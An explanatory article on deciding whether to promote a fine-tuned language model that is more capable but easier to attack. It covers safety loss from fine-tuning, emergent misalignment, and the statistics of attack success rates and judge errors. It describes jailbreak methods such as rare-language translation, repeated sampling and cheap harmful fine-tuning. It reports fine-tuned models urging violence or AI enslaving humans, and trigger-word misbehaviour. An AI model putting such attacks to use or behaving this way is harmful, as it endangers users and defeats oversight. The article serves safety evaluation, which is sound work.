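# Deciding whether to release a fine-tuned AI model that is more capable but easier to attack

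## What a promotion gate decides

Developers usually keep training a language model after it enters service, typically on a fairly narrow set of examples, to make it better at some job. Each round of training produces a new version, which may not deserve to replace the old one. A promotion gate is the set of tests, limits and approvals that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The model in service is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. Promotion means moving a candidate to a stage with more users or more authority, up to public release.

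The decision is easy when a candidate model is better or worse than the incumbent at everything. It is harder when the candidate does its job better but prompts written to make it misbehave also succeed more often. In a hypothetical example, a company's customer-support model answers questions about orders, refunds and accounts. The incumbent scores 70 out of 100 on the company's test of support tasks, and a newly trained candidate scores 78. On a set of hostile prompts, attackers get what they want from the incumbent 3% of the time and from the candidate 6% of the time. The company must decide whether to put the candidate into service.

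### Fine-tuning and checkpoints

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes it, developers provide example prompts with correct responses, often written by people, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it answers similarly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program shifts the weights towards the responses that scored well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains this process for outside developers. OpenAI uses both methods to train ChatGPT's models. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses and then runs reinforcement learning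 on a mixture of signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

During a training run, software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The developers pick one, not necessarily the last, as the candidate.

A candidate is a complete model, not the incumbent with a skill added, so it can lose abilities the incumbent had even while its average score rises. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small model in rounds to predict what short programs print. In the third round, each of four new versions answered more exam items correctly than its predecessor, but got wrong between 14% and 30% of the items the predecessor had right. Some of this change was due to chance, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed also changed which items came out right. Large developers' upgrades can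 cause similar but smaller losses. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a tool that judges search results lost 6.7% of its correct judgements when it moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

### What the team measures

| Term | Meaning | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability metric | A score for how well the model does its job | The model resolves 78 of 100 test tickets correctly |
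| Attack success rate | The share of adversarial test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted | In 6 of 100 hostile prompts, the model grants a forbidden refund or reveals account data |
| Over-refusal | Refusing or diluting a legitimate request | A customer asks how to close her own account and the model declines "for security reasons" |
| Slice | A predefined part of the evaluation, such as one harm category, language or attack type | Hostile prompts in Spanish |
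| Tolerance | The largest worsening on a metric that the team has agreed in advance to accept | The attack success rate may rise by one percentage point |
| Hard limit | A safety requirement that no gain on another metric can offset | The model never reads out another customer's card number |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce harmful behaviour. Because most customers never attack the model, a rate of 6% does not mean that 6% of customers see something harmful. A candidate has an adversarial safety regression when it behaves harmfully under attack more often than the incumbent. Over-refusal should be measured alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

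Slices matter because an update can raise the overall score while degrading the one slice that some customer depends on. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) starts from this problem. The support candidate's overall 6%, for example, could be 4% on nine equal slices and 24% on the tenth. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a model can also satisfy a limit on its average safety loss and still get worse on a sizeable fraction of individual safety prompts.

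A tolerance lets a candidate model replace the incumbent even if it is slightly worse. *OmniPilot* (2026), which advises operators on how to run language models on shared computing clusters, sets a simple tolerance for a model that predicts performance, not for a chatbot. A candidate may not replace the incumbent if its error is more than 0.5 percentage points higher. In the promotion that the paper records, the error rose by 0.3 points, from 5.89% to 6.19%, and the candidate replaced the incumbent.

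Teams can use such a permission more than once, so with a tolerance of one point per promotion, five promotions could take the support model from 3% to 8% without a failed test. *Regimes* (2026) describes a related weakness in a gate that compares each candidate only with the current system. A series of promotions, each harmless within the noise, can leave the final system no better than an intermediate version. Also comparing every candidate with one fixed earlier model would expose this drift.

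### The stages before general release

Teams normally release a candidate model in stages. They first experiment with it on stored test sets, where a failure harms nobody. Employees then use it, which software companies call dogfooding. The team then gives it to a small group of real users before general release.

OpenAI's account of how it updated ChatGPT in 2025 follows roughly this order. A candidate first went through offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts on the staff also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks". The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. If the candidate still looked like an improvement, the company ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old one to others and compares the results.

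Many teams run a shadow test before any user sees the new model's answers. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), which describes Google's software for running trained models, explains the method. The old version keeps answering every request while the software copies a sample of the traffic to the new version, and engineers compare the outputs. This takes more computing power, but it doesn't expose users to the new version's bugs. The paper calls this a canary, a word most engineers now use for a release to a small share of real users. The whole sequence can be slow for vendors with business customers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release process for models that detect attacks on other models. It takes several days to weeks, with customers moving across gradually and the old version ready to be restored.

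The stages differ in what they can reveal about attacks. OpenAI's A/B tests measured satisfaction through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A few days of testing with a few thousand ordinary customers would probably show whether the support candidate resolves more tickets, but it would reveal very little about the jump from 3% to 6%, because hardly any of those customers would be trying to break the model. Most of the evidence on attacks therefore has to come from the experimental stage, before results from live users arrive.

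### Verdicts, and the option of changing nothing

At each stage the team can promote the candidate outright or with restrictions, for example without the power to issue refunds. If the test set was too small to settle the question, it is sensible to hold the candidate until there is more evidence. If the fault is clear and looks fixable, the team repairs the model and tests it again, preferably on fresh cases. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired model as a new attempt that needs new test data, unless the team planned for repeated testing in advance. The team can also abandon the candidate, which is the best choice in some cases.

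In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) automated a simpler version for a marketing assistant. The gate promotes a build if it reaches the thresholds on all five measures, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. It rejects a build if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and holds anything in between for people to review. If the safety test consisted only of the hostile prompts, it seems reasonable that the gate would hold the support candidate, at 94%, and pass the incumbent, at 97%. But the thresholds are fixed and don't depend on the incumbent's scores, so a model whose safety pass rate fell from 99% to 95% would still meet the safety threshold. And since 70% of 95% is 66.5%, a build could fail a third of its safety tests without being rejected outright. The gate marked two builds for rejection over 38 test runs, both for citing evidence too rarely,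 so the study is weak support for the safety threshold in particular.

The incumbent stays in service unless the candidate is fully promoted, so the team is choosing between two models. Zhang and colleagues base their procedure on this: it returns the exact existing model when the evidence for a candidate is insufficient. The support candidate has a task score of 78, but customers who do not get it lose only the eight points it gains over the incumbent. Likewise, of the six points in its attack success rate, only the three it adds count against it. *Beyond Average Safety* measures safety loss against the original model for a similar reason, to separate the damage that fine-tuning did from the difficulty of the prompt.

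A company that holds its model's weights can keep the incumbent for as long as it likes, but a company that rents its model can keep it only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI, for example, is winding down its fine-tuning platform and will keep customers' fine-tuned models available only until it retires the base models underneath them. Companies that rent would be wise to find out the retirement date before a candidate fails.

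### Where promotion gates come from

Software engineers run automated tests on each new build, release it to a few users first, and return to the previous build if something breaks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls staged rollout standard practice in software engineering, but says there has been little formal study of how to apply it to machine-learning models whose input data keep shifting.

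A machine-learning model can load without an error and still make worse predictions than the model before it, so teams needed to check more than whether the program runs. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes the platform Google built for this. It compared each new model with a fixed threshold and with a baseline, such as the model then in production. If the new model failed either check, the platform withheld it and alerted the product team. In the Google Play app store, where new models arrived daily, this kept engineers from accidentally releasing half-trained ones. The ML Test Score, a checklist by Breck and colleagues, includes similar checks. *SmartChoices* (2023), which rates a machine-learning service against that checklist, lists items on validating quality before serving, checking important slices of the data, trying the model on a small scale first and being able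 to roll it back.

Two details of the Google account still apply. First, no product team asked for validation when the platform first offered it, and few switched it on, partly because a failed check could leave them serving an old model. Teams became eager to use it after they had a production problem that it would have prevented. Second, Baylor and colleagues found the thresholds hard to set. Tight thresholds produced so many alerts that people began to ignore them, while loose ones caught dramatic failures but might miss subtle ones, which could easily include a doubling from 3% to 6%.

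The other detail is the word "safe", which in 2017 meant that serving the model would not crash the system or use too much memory. That definition did not cover hostile users, and some present-day gates still do not. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, has a careful set of promotion gates. The developer fixes the conditions before the run. The new checkpoint must beat the base model by more than chance variation on at least 500 held-out examples (examples kept out of training), under the same evaluation script. It must also not drift too far from its reference model, and no more than about 5% of its outputs may be malformed. Verma writes that "gates turn judgment into procedure", but the list has no safety test, so the support candidate might meet every condition with its attack success rate doubled.

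### A present-day set of rules

Newer teaching material does include safety. *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs*, a course that Sharon Zhou of the chip maker AMD teaches on the education platform DeepLearning.AI, gives an example of go/no-go rules for moving a model out of development:

- the overall quality score must reach a set level;
- on certain named slices, the model may not get worse at all;
- safety has a strict cap;
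- the skill that the team set out to improve must improve meaningfully, since otherwise there is no point in deploying the model;
- answer formats and tool calls must be correct within set limits;
- efficiency and running costs must stay within budget.

A model that passes the gate goes to a shadow test and has to meet further rules before it reaches production. In the course's example, the shadow test runs on at least 5,000 requests over 24 hours.

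The support candidate appears to meet the rule about the target skill, since eight points is a meaningful gain by most standards. Whether it passes on safety depends on which kind of rule the team wrote. If attack success is one of the slices on which no regression is allowed, the candidate fails. If the team set a cap on attack success instead, the candidate fails at 5% and passes at 10%, and with the 10% cap the team could release it without noticing that the rate has doubled. A team that wants both protections has to write both rules before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose a cap that the candidate passes.

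The 78 is an average over test tickets, so it is not enough to decide the matter. The model may have improved on simple questions about delivery times but become worse at refund disputes, or the gain may come from test tickets that are more like the training examples than like next month's tickets. The 78 also doesn't measure over-refusal unless the test includes legitimate requests that look suspicious.

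The 6% attack success rate doesn't settle the decision either. If the successful attacks produce a rude poem, the company may be able to accept twice as many of them, but if they expose other customers' addresses, the current model's 3% was already too high. The figure also leaves out external safeguards, such as a filter on the model's outputs, which might stop most of the additional failures or none of them. Its reliability also depends on how many attacks the team tried. With 200 hostile prompts, 3% is six successes and 6% is twelve, and chance could account for a good part of that difference. The true rise might be close to zero or well above three points. A team with a tolerance of one point would need a non-inferiority test, which passes a candidate only if the evidence shows that its loss is smaller than the tolerance.

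## Why fine-tuning for capability can weaken safety

Suppose the company trained its candidate support model on several thousand good answers to customers. None of those answers grants a forbidden refund or reveals account data, yet under attack the candidate does these things twice as often as the incumbent. Researchers have measured this kind of safety loss in many models since 2023. They can explain reasonably well how it happens, but they disagree about how much of it a developer could avoid.

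### How harmless training data can undo refusals

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Later, safety training makes the model much more likely to decline certain requests, but the model keeps most of what it knows about them. Safety training does this with only a limited change to the weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* studied three common methods of safety training on synthetic data and found that they made only very small changes to the weights it examined.

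Much of the change affects how a reply begins. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with versions that had no safety training, and found that their replies differed mainly in the first few tokens. On harmful test prompts, the safety-trained Llama 2 began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the prompts, but to only 2% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of the protection therefore comes from the opening words, and a model that stops opening this way has little else to prevent a harmful answer.

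Fine-tuning can weaken that habit without anyone intending it. For each training example, the training program tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −log P(example answer | prompt)

P is the probability that the model gives the example answer to that prompt. The formula has no term for refusals, so the program will overwrite the model's tendency to refuse wherever that helps it match the examples. The examples also tend to train the model to help, since a set of good support answers covers thousands of requests and helping is the right response to almost every one.

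Qi and colleagues tracked this process in Llama 2 while fine-tuning it on deliberately harmful examples. Training changed the first few tokens most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. They think the same shallowness probably explains the smaller safety losses from harmless data, though this experiment used only harmful data.

Studies of model weights support the idea that harmless data can gradually weaken safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that during harmless fine-tuning, models' weights drifted further and further in directions linked to harmful answers. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that updates that improve performance on a task tend to conflict with those that preserve safety. Safety may weaken even when the training data doesn't push the model towards compliance. In *Rethinking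 Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights. At a certain level of noise, the refusals disappeared, while the model's general usefulness declined only slowly.

### The first experiments and newer models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They then fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

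| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training the same model on ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but stressed obedience, took it from 0% to 87.3%. The starting figures differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions to the model. The second result is fairly direct evidence that training data can weaken refusals just by rewarding compliance.

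Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened safety less. In both models, safety consistently worsened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so results are worth reporting separately for each harm category.

Both models are now old, but the weakness persists. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned several newer open models on ten harmful examples each. Afterwards, attacks on Gemma 2 2B succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three of the paper's adversarial benchmarks. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights became similarly vulnerable, so its larger size did not protect it.

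Newer results on fine-tuning with harmless data are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. For each pair of model and task, they kept the most accurate checkpoint, as a developer probably would, and asked it 1,840 harmful questions. Accuracy rose in all 16 pairs, while the share of harmful answers rose in 11 and fell in five. That share rose from 9.4% to 17.1% for Llama 3.2 1B trained on yes/no reading questions, and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3 4B trained on mathematics.

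The biggest improvements all came from that Qwen model, which started with the worst safety. The other three models started below 10%, and in ten of their twelve results the rate rose or fell by less than three points. The two largest rises in the study are doubtful because they came from Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, which had begun to answer safety questions with single letters, and the automatic judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. Most of the questions were plain requests that didn't try to trick the model, so the results provide little evidence about determined attackers.

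### What the theory says about a trade-off

If improving capability always reduced safety, a team could only decide how much of a reduction to accept. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, tried to work out mathematically what the size of the reduction depends on. They measure safety and capability each by a "gap", which is the model's average loss on the relevant data minus the lowest possible loss on that data, so a smaller gap means a safer or more capable model.

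They analyse two strategies for protecting safety during fine-tuning. In the first, the developer mixes safety examples into the training data and minimises

task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ is the weight given to safety. The vendor has often not published the original safety data, so the developer uses a substitute. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting safety gap. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and the rest grows with the difference between the substitute and the original data, in both prompts and answers. A heavier weight on safety therefore helps only as far as the substitute resembles the original.

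The corresponding bound on capability is

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ s(x) · D(x)

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. s(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two data sets' answers to x, which measures how much the answers differ and is zero if they are the same. The two aims conflict where the data sets give different answers to the same prompt. In the support example, safety examples about explosives would hardly interfere with the task, but a safety example that refuses a refund without an order number would interfere with a task example that grants the same refund.

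The second strategy uses no safety data. The developer keeps the new weights within a distance r of the incumbent's, and

safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L × r

where L is how steeply the safety loss can change near the incumbent's weights. If L is large, even a short move can be dangerous. For capability, the bound is

capability gap after ≤ capability gap before − g² / 2S

where g is the slope of the task loss at the incumbent's weights and S limits how fast that slope changes. The guaranteed gain is largest when the task loss falls steeply from the incumbent's starting point. The distance r does not appear in this bound, so the theorem doesn't show how much capability a tighter limit would cost.

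These results rest on strong assumptions. For the first strategy, the model must be able to reproduce the original safety answers, the substitute answers and the task answers exactly, and the log probabilities it assigns must have a ceiling. For the second, the losses must change smoothly near the incumbent's weights. Both analyses also concern the best solution to the training problem, which a real training run may not reach.

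The theorems prove less than the paper's title suggests. They give upper bounds, which limit how large a loss can be but do not show that there must be one. Under the first strategy, there is no trade-off if the safety data and the task data share no prompts, because the sum is then zero and the developer can raise λ as far as they like without losing capability.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with λ between 0.1 and 0.9 and found that better task performance came with a larger safety gap. Their "safety" data was Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and the safety gap measured how well the model still matched those answers. Training on code edits, which overlapped little with the safety data, gave the smallest capability gap. Limiting the distance between old and new weights protected safety but held capability back more than mixing in safety data did.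 The experiments did not test attacks on the model, so it is unknown whether attack success rates would follow the same curve.

### The case that much of the loss is avoidable

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the damage to poor training choices. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), the batch size (how many examples the program averages for each update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly in the ordinary way, its attack success rate was 16.0%. With better settings, the rate was 4.6%, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of following instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. The first model's greater vulnerability therefore did not come with any gain in usefulness over the second.

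On Alpaca, attack success fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. The choice of data also mattered, since a model trained on 15,000 examples from Orca had an attack success rate of zero. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that high learning rates and small batches generally increased the damage to safety.

Kim and colleagues then ran wider tests on three models trained on Dolly. Each cell gives the result with ordinary settings, then with the better ones.

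| Model | Attack success, plain harmful requests | Attack success, jailbreak prompts | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Better settings helped a great deal against plain requests but much less against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. About half or more of the jailbreaks still worked. The comparison includes only fine-tuned models, so it does not show how many would have worked before fine-tuning. The score on harmless prompts fell by five to nine points in every model, which suggests that some of the extra safety was over-refusal. This drop may be partly avoidable, because averaging the weights over the course of training gave a higher score on harmless prompts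 than the better settings did in all three models. It also cut attack success on plain requests further.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between capability and safety. They tested a training method that limits changes to safety-related weights. On mathematics with Qwen3 4B, it gave higher accuracy than ordinary training (79% against 73%) and fewer harmful answers (7% against 8%). On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy by at least four points.

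The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues identify conditions under which safety and capability can conflict, mainly when the two datasets give different answers to similar prompts. Kim and colleagues show that a measured loss can be several times larger than necessary, at least in models of one to seven billion weights. Nobody has yet shown how small the loss can be for a given task. Some of the support candidate's three-point rise is probably avoidable, but there is no good reason to assume that all of it is.

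### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, including some that recommended violence and others that asserted AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

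On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

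The code's flaws alone do not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Neither that model nor one trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. On this view, an assistant that gives users insecure code without telling them appears to have bad intentions, and training makes the model more like that assistant in general.

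*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives this idea some support. It identified a pattern of internal activity that a Qwen model already had before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as an open question.

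The models trained on insecure code mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so a promotion gate that tests only such requests could pass a badly misaligned candidate. The gate also needs ordinary, open-ended questions unrelated to the candidate's job. For the support model, these might include requests for advice about health, money or a family quarrel.

Honesty also needs testing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

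Some of the questions should look like the training data. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a format close to the training format, including from some models that had seemed unaffected. The support team could put its unrelated questions inside the usual ticket template. A clean result would still not be conclusive, because fine-tuning can also produce models that misbehave only when a particular word appears in the prompt.

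*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and also reports refusal, capability and coherence. It pairs each model trained on harmful data with a control trained on matching harmless data. Comparing the two helps a team tell whether the harmful content caused a change or whether similar training on harmless data would have caused it too.

Most companies do not train on deliberately bad answers, and the secure-code result is reassuring for those with sound data. But bad examples can get in by accident, for instance if old support transcripts include employees giving customers false reasons for denying a refund. The studies described here did not test such data, so the size of the risk is unknown, but the risk is a good reason to read a sample of the transcripts before training.

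Changing the training settings may not help much in such cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Stopping early would have sacrificed some of the skill in Betley and colleagues' experiments, because the model was still getting better at its task while misalignment was growing.

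### What one training run can establish

The support candidate gained eight points on its task and lost three points under attack. These figures come from one training run, with one set of data and settings. Another run might score 78 on the task with an attack success rate of 3.5%, or 76 with no loss under attack. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers also usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, because computing time is expensive. Published studies even disagree about whether training for more epochs makes a model more or less harmful.

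The team should therefore assume the trade-off is specific to this run until it has tried others. It should first try a lower learning rate, a larger batch, and an earlier or later checkpoint, and check how much results vary between runs by chance. If several reasonable runs all lose about three points, the team has better grounds for thinking that learning the skill itself weakens safety. If the failures cluster around refunds, the safety and support examples may be inconsistent about when to grant one, in which case the company has to settle its refund policy before more training can help.

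In the meantime, the release decision has to be based on the current candidate. A better training run may be possible, which is a reason to attempt one, but the model customers would get still has an attack success rate of 6%.

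## Measuring a safety regression under attack

The support candidate's attack success rate of 6% and the incumbent's 3% depend on how the testers designed the test. They chose the hostile prompts, how hard to attack, how often to try, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the judge (a person or program that labels each answer harmful or harmless). Changing any of these can move the rate for the same model by far more than the three-point gap between the two. The rates are comparable only if the testers treated both models alike, and even then the judge may make different mistakes on each.

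### Prompts and sampling settings

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often make the same kind of mistake as a medical trial that calls a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate.

The choice of prompts can distort the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. Fine-tuning for helpfulness will probably make a model answer more borderline requests, and with a badly chosen prompt set, that improvement would look like a safety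 regression. The support team should therefore check that complying with each "hostile" prompt would break the company's rules.

Attack prompts are also stronger in some harm categories than in others. If 10% of refund attacks succeed and 2% of privacy attacks do, the privacy prompts may simply be weaker. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent on the same refund prompts avoids this problem.

The sampling settings matter because language models usually choose each token partly at random. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give more varied answers. A random seed fixes the random choices. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal,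 partial compliance and full compliance. Some verdicts differed between seeds even at temperature zero, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89% of the requests about copyrighted text as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that models' responses are unstable when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. In the support example, a refund request with a plausible excuse might be such a case.

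These changes do not cancel out in a small test. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran a 100-prompt attack test with five seeds on each of six models, and the standard deviation of the safety rate reached 4.8 points. If the support team ran a test of that size once on each model, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Both models also need to be tested with the same settings, preferably the ones customers will encounter, including the company's standing instructions to the model.

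### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The table applies this to two models whose success rates on a single try are 1% and 2%.

| Tries | Model with 1% | Model with 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1 point |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9 points |
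| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% | under 1 point |

With a tolerance of one point, the same change in the model is at the limit after one try, far over it after 100, and within it after 500. A tolerance therefore means little unless the team also states the number of tries.

Published results often compare attacks that were given different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 scored 89% and another 31%. The testers allowed the first attack 392 answers for each request and the second only one. An attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B just by asking each unaltered question 50 times at a high temperature. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88%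 on that model, though with a different judge.

The formula can mislead when tries are correlated. Repeated tries at one request are equally affected by its difficulty, so if 50 have failed, the request is probably a hard one and the next try will probably fail too. Suppose the average single-try success rate is 1% because attacks succeed 10% of the time on one request in ten and never on the others. After 100 tries at each request, attacks will have succeeded at least once on nearly all the vulnerable requests, so the overall success rate will be about 10%, but the formula gives 63%.

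Suppose fine-tuning doubles the single-try rate to 2%. If it did so by making twice as many requests vulnerable, the rate after 100 tries rises to about 20%. If it made the same requests succeed twice as often, the rate after 100 tries stays at about 10%, because a persistent attacker could already succeed with all of them. A single-try test cannot distinguish these cases, because the single-try rate is 2% in both.

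When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 2, the attack success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate after 49 tries climbed. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on any one try, while more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, on any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, it usually shrinks much more slowly, because some problems have very low success rates.

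The attacker's goal also matters. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for each attempt from one who keeps trying the same request. The simple formula with the average rate is correct for the first attacker, as long as each choice is independent. In the support example, this attacker might accept any forbidden refund. For someone who wants one particular customer's address, the chance of success depends on how difficult that request is.

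It is safest to run the repeated tries on both models instead of extrapolating. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends plotting the share of requests jailbroken against the number of tries. The team can then see whether the candidate is more vulnerable to casual attackers, persistent ones or both.

### Errors by the judge

Few teams can afford to have people read every answer, so most use another language model as the judge. A judge makes two kinds of error. Its hit rate is the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For a single try at each prompt, the rate the team observes is on average

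observed rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both have a true rate of 2%, and the judge has a hit rate of 90% on both. On the incumbent's answers its false-alarm rate is 1%, and on the candidate's it is 5%. The observed rates are then

incumbent: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%

candidate: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

The two models are equally safe, although this looks like a worse regression than the support candidate's. Most answers are harmless, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds a lot to the total.

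A judge's errors can also hide a regression. If the candidate's true rate of harmful answers were 4%, and the judge caught only 45% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless answers, the observed rate would again be 2.8%.

Fine-tuning can plausibly cause such shifts in a judge's errors because it changes how a model writes. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, for example, it led to single-letter answers that misled the judge. Using the same judge for both models does not solve the problem, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each misbehave half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports misbehavior rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other because its balance of false alarms and misses differs between them.

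An attack's measured success rate can vary enormously with the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into a language rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% under a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the final answers from one model, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. Another attack, based on fictional scenes, had a success rate of zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model.

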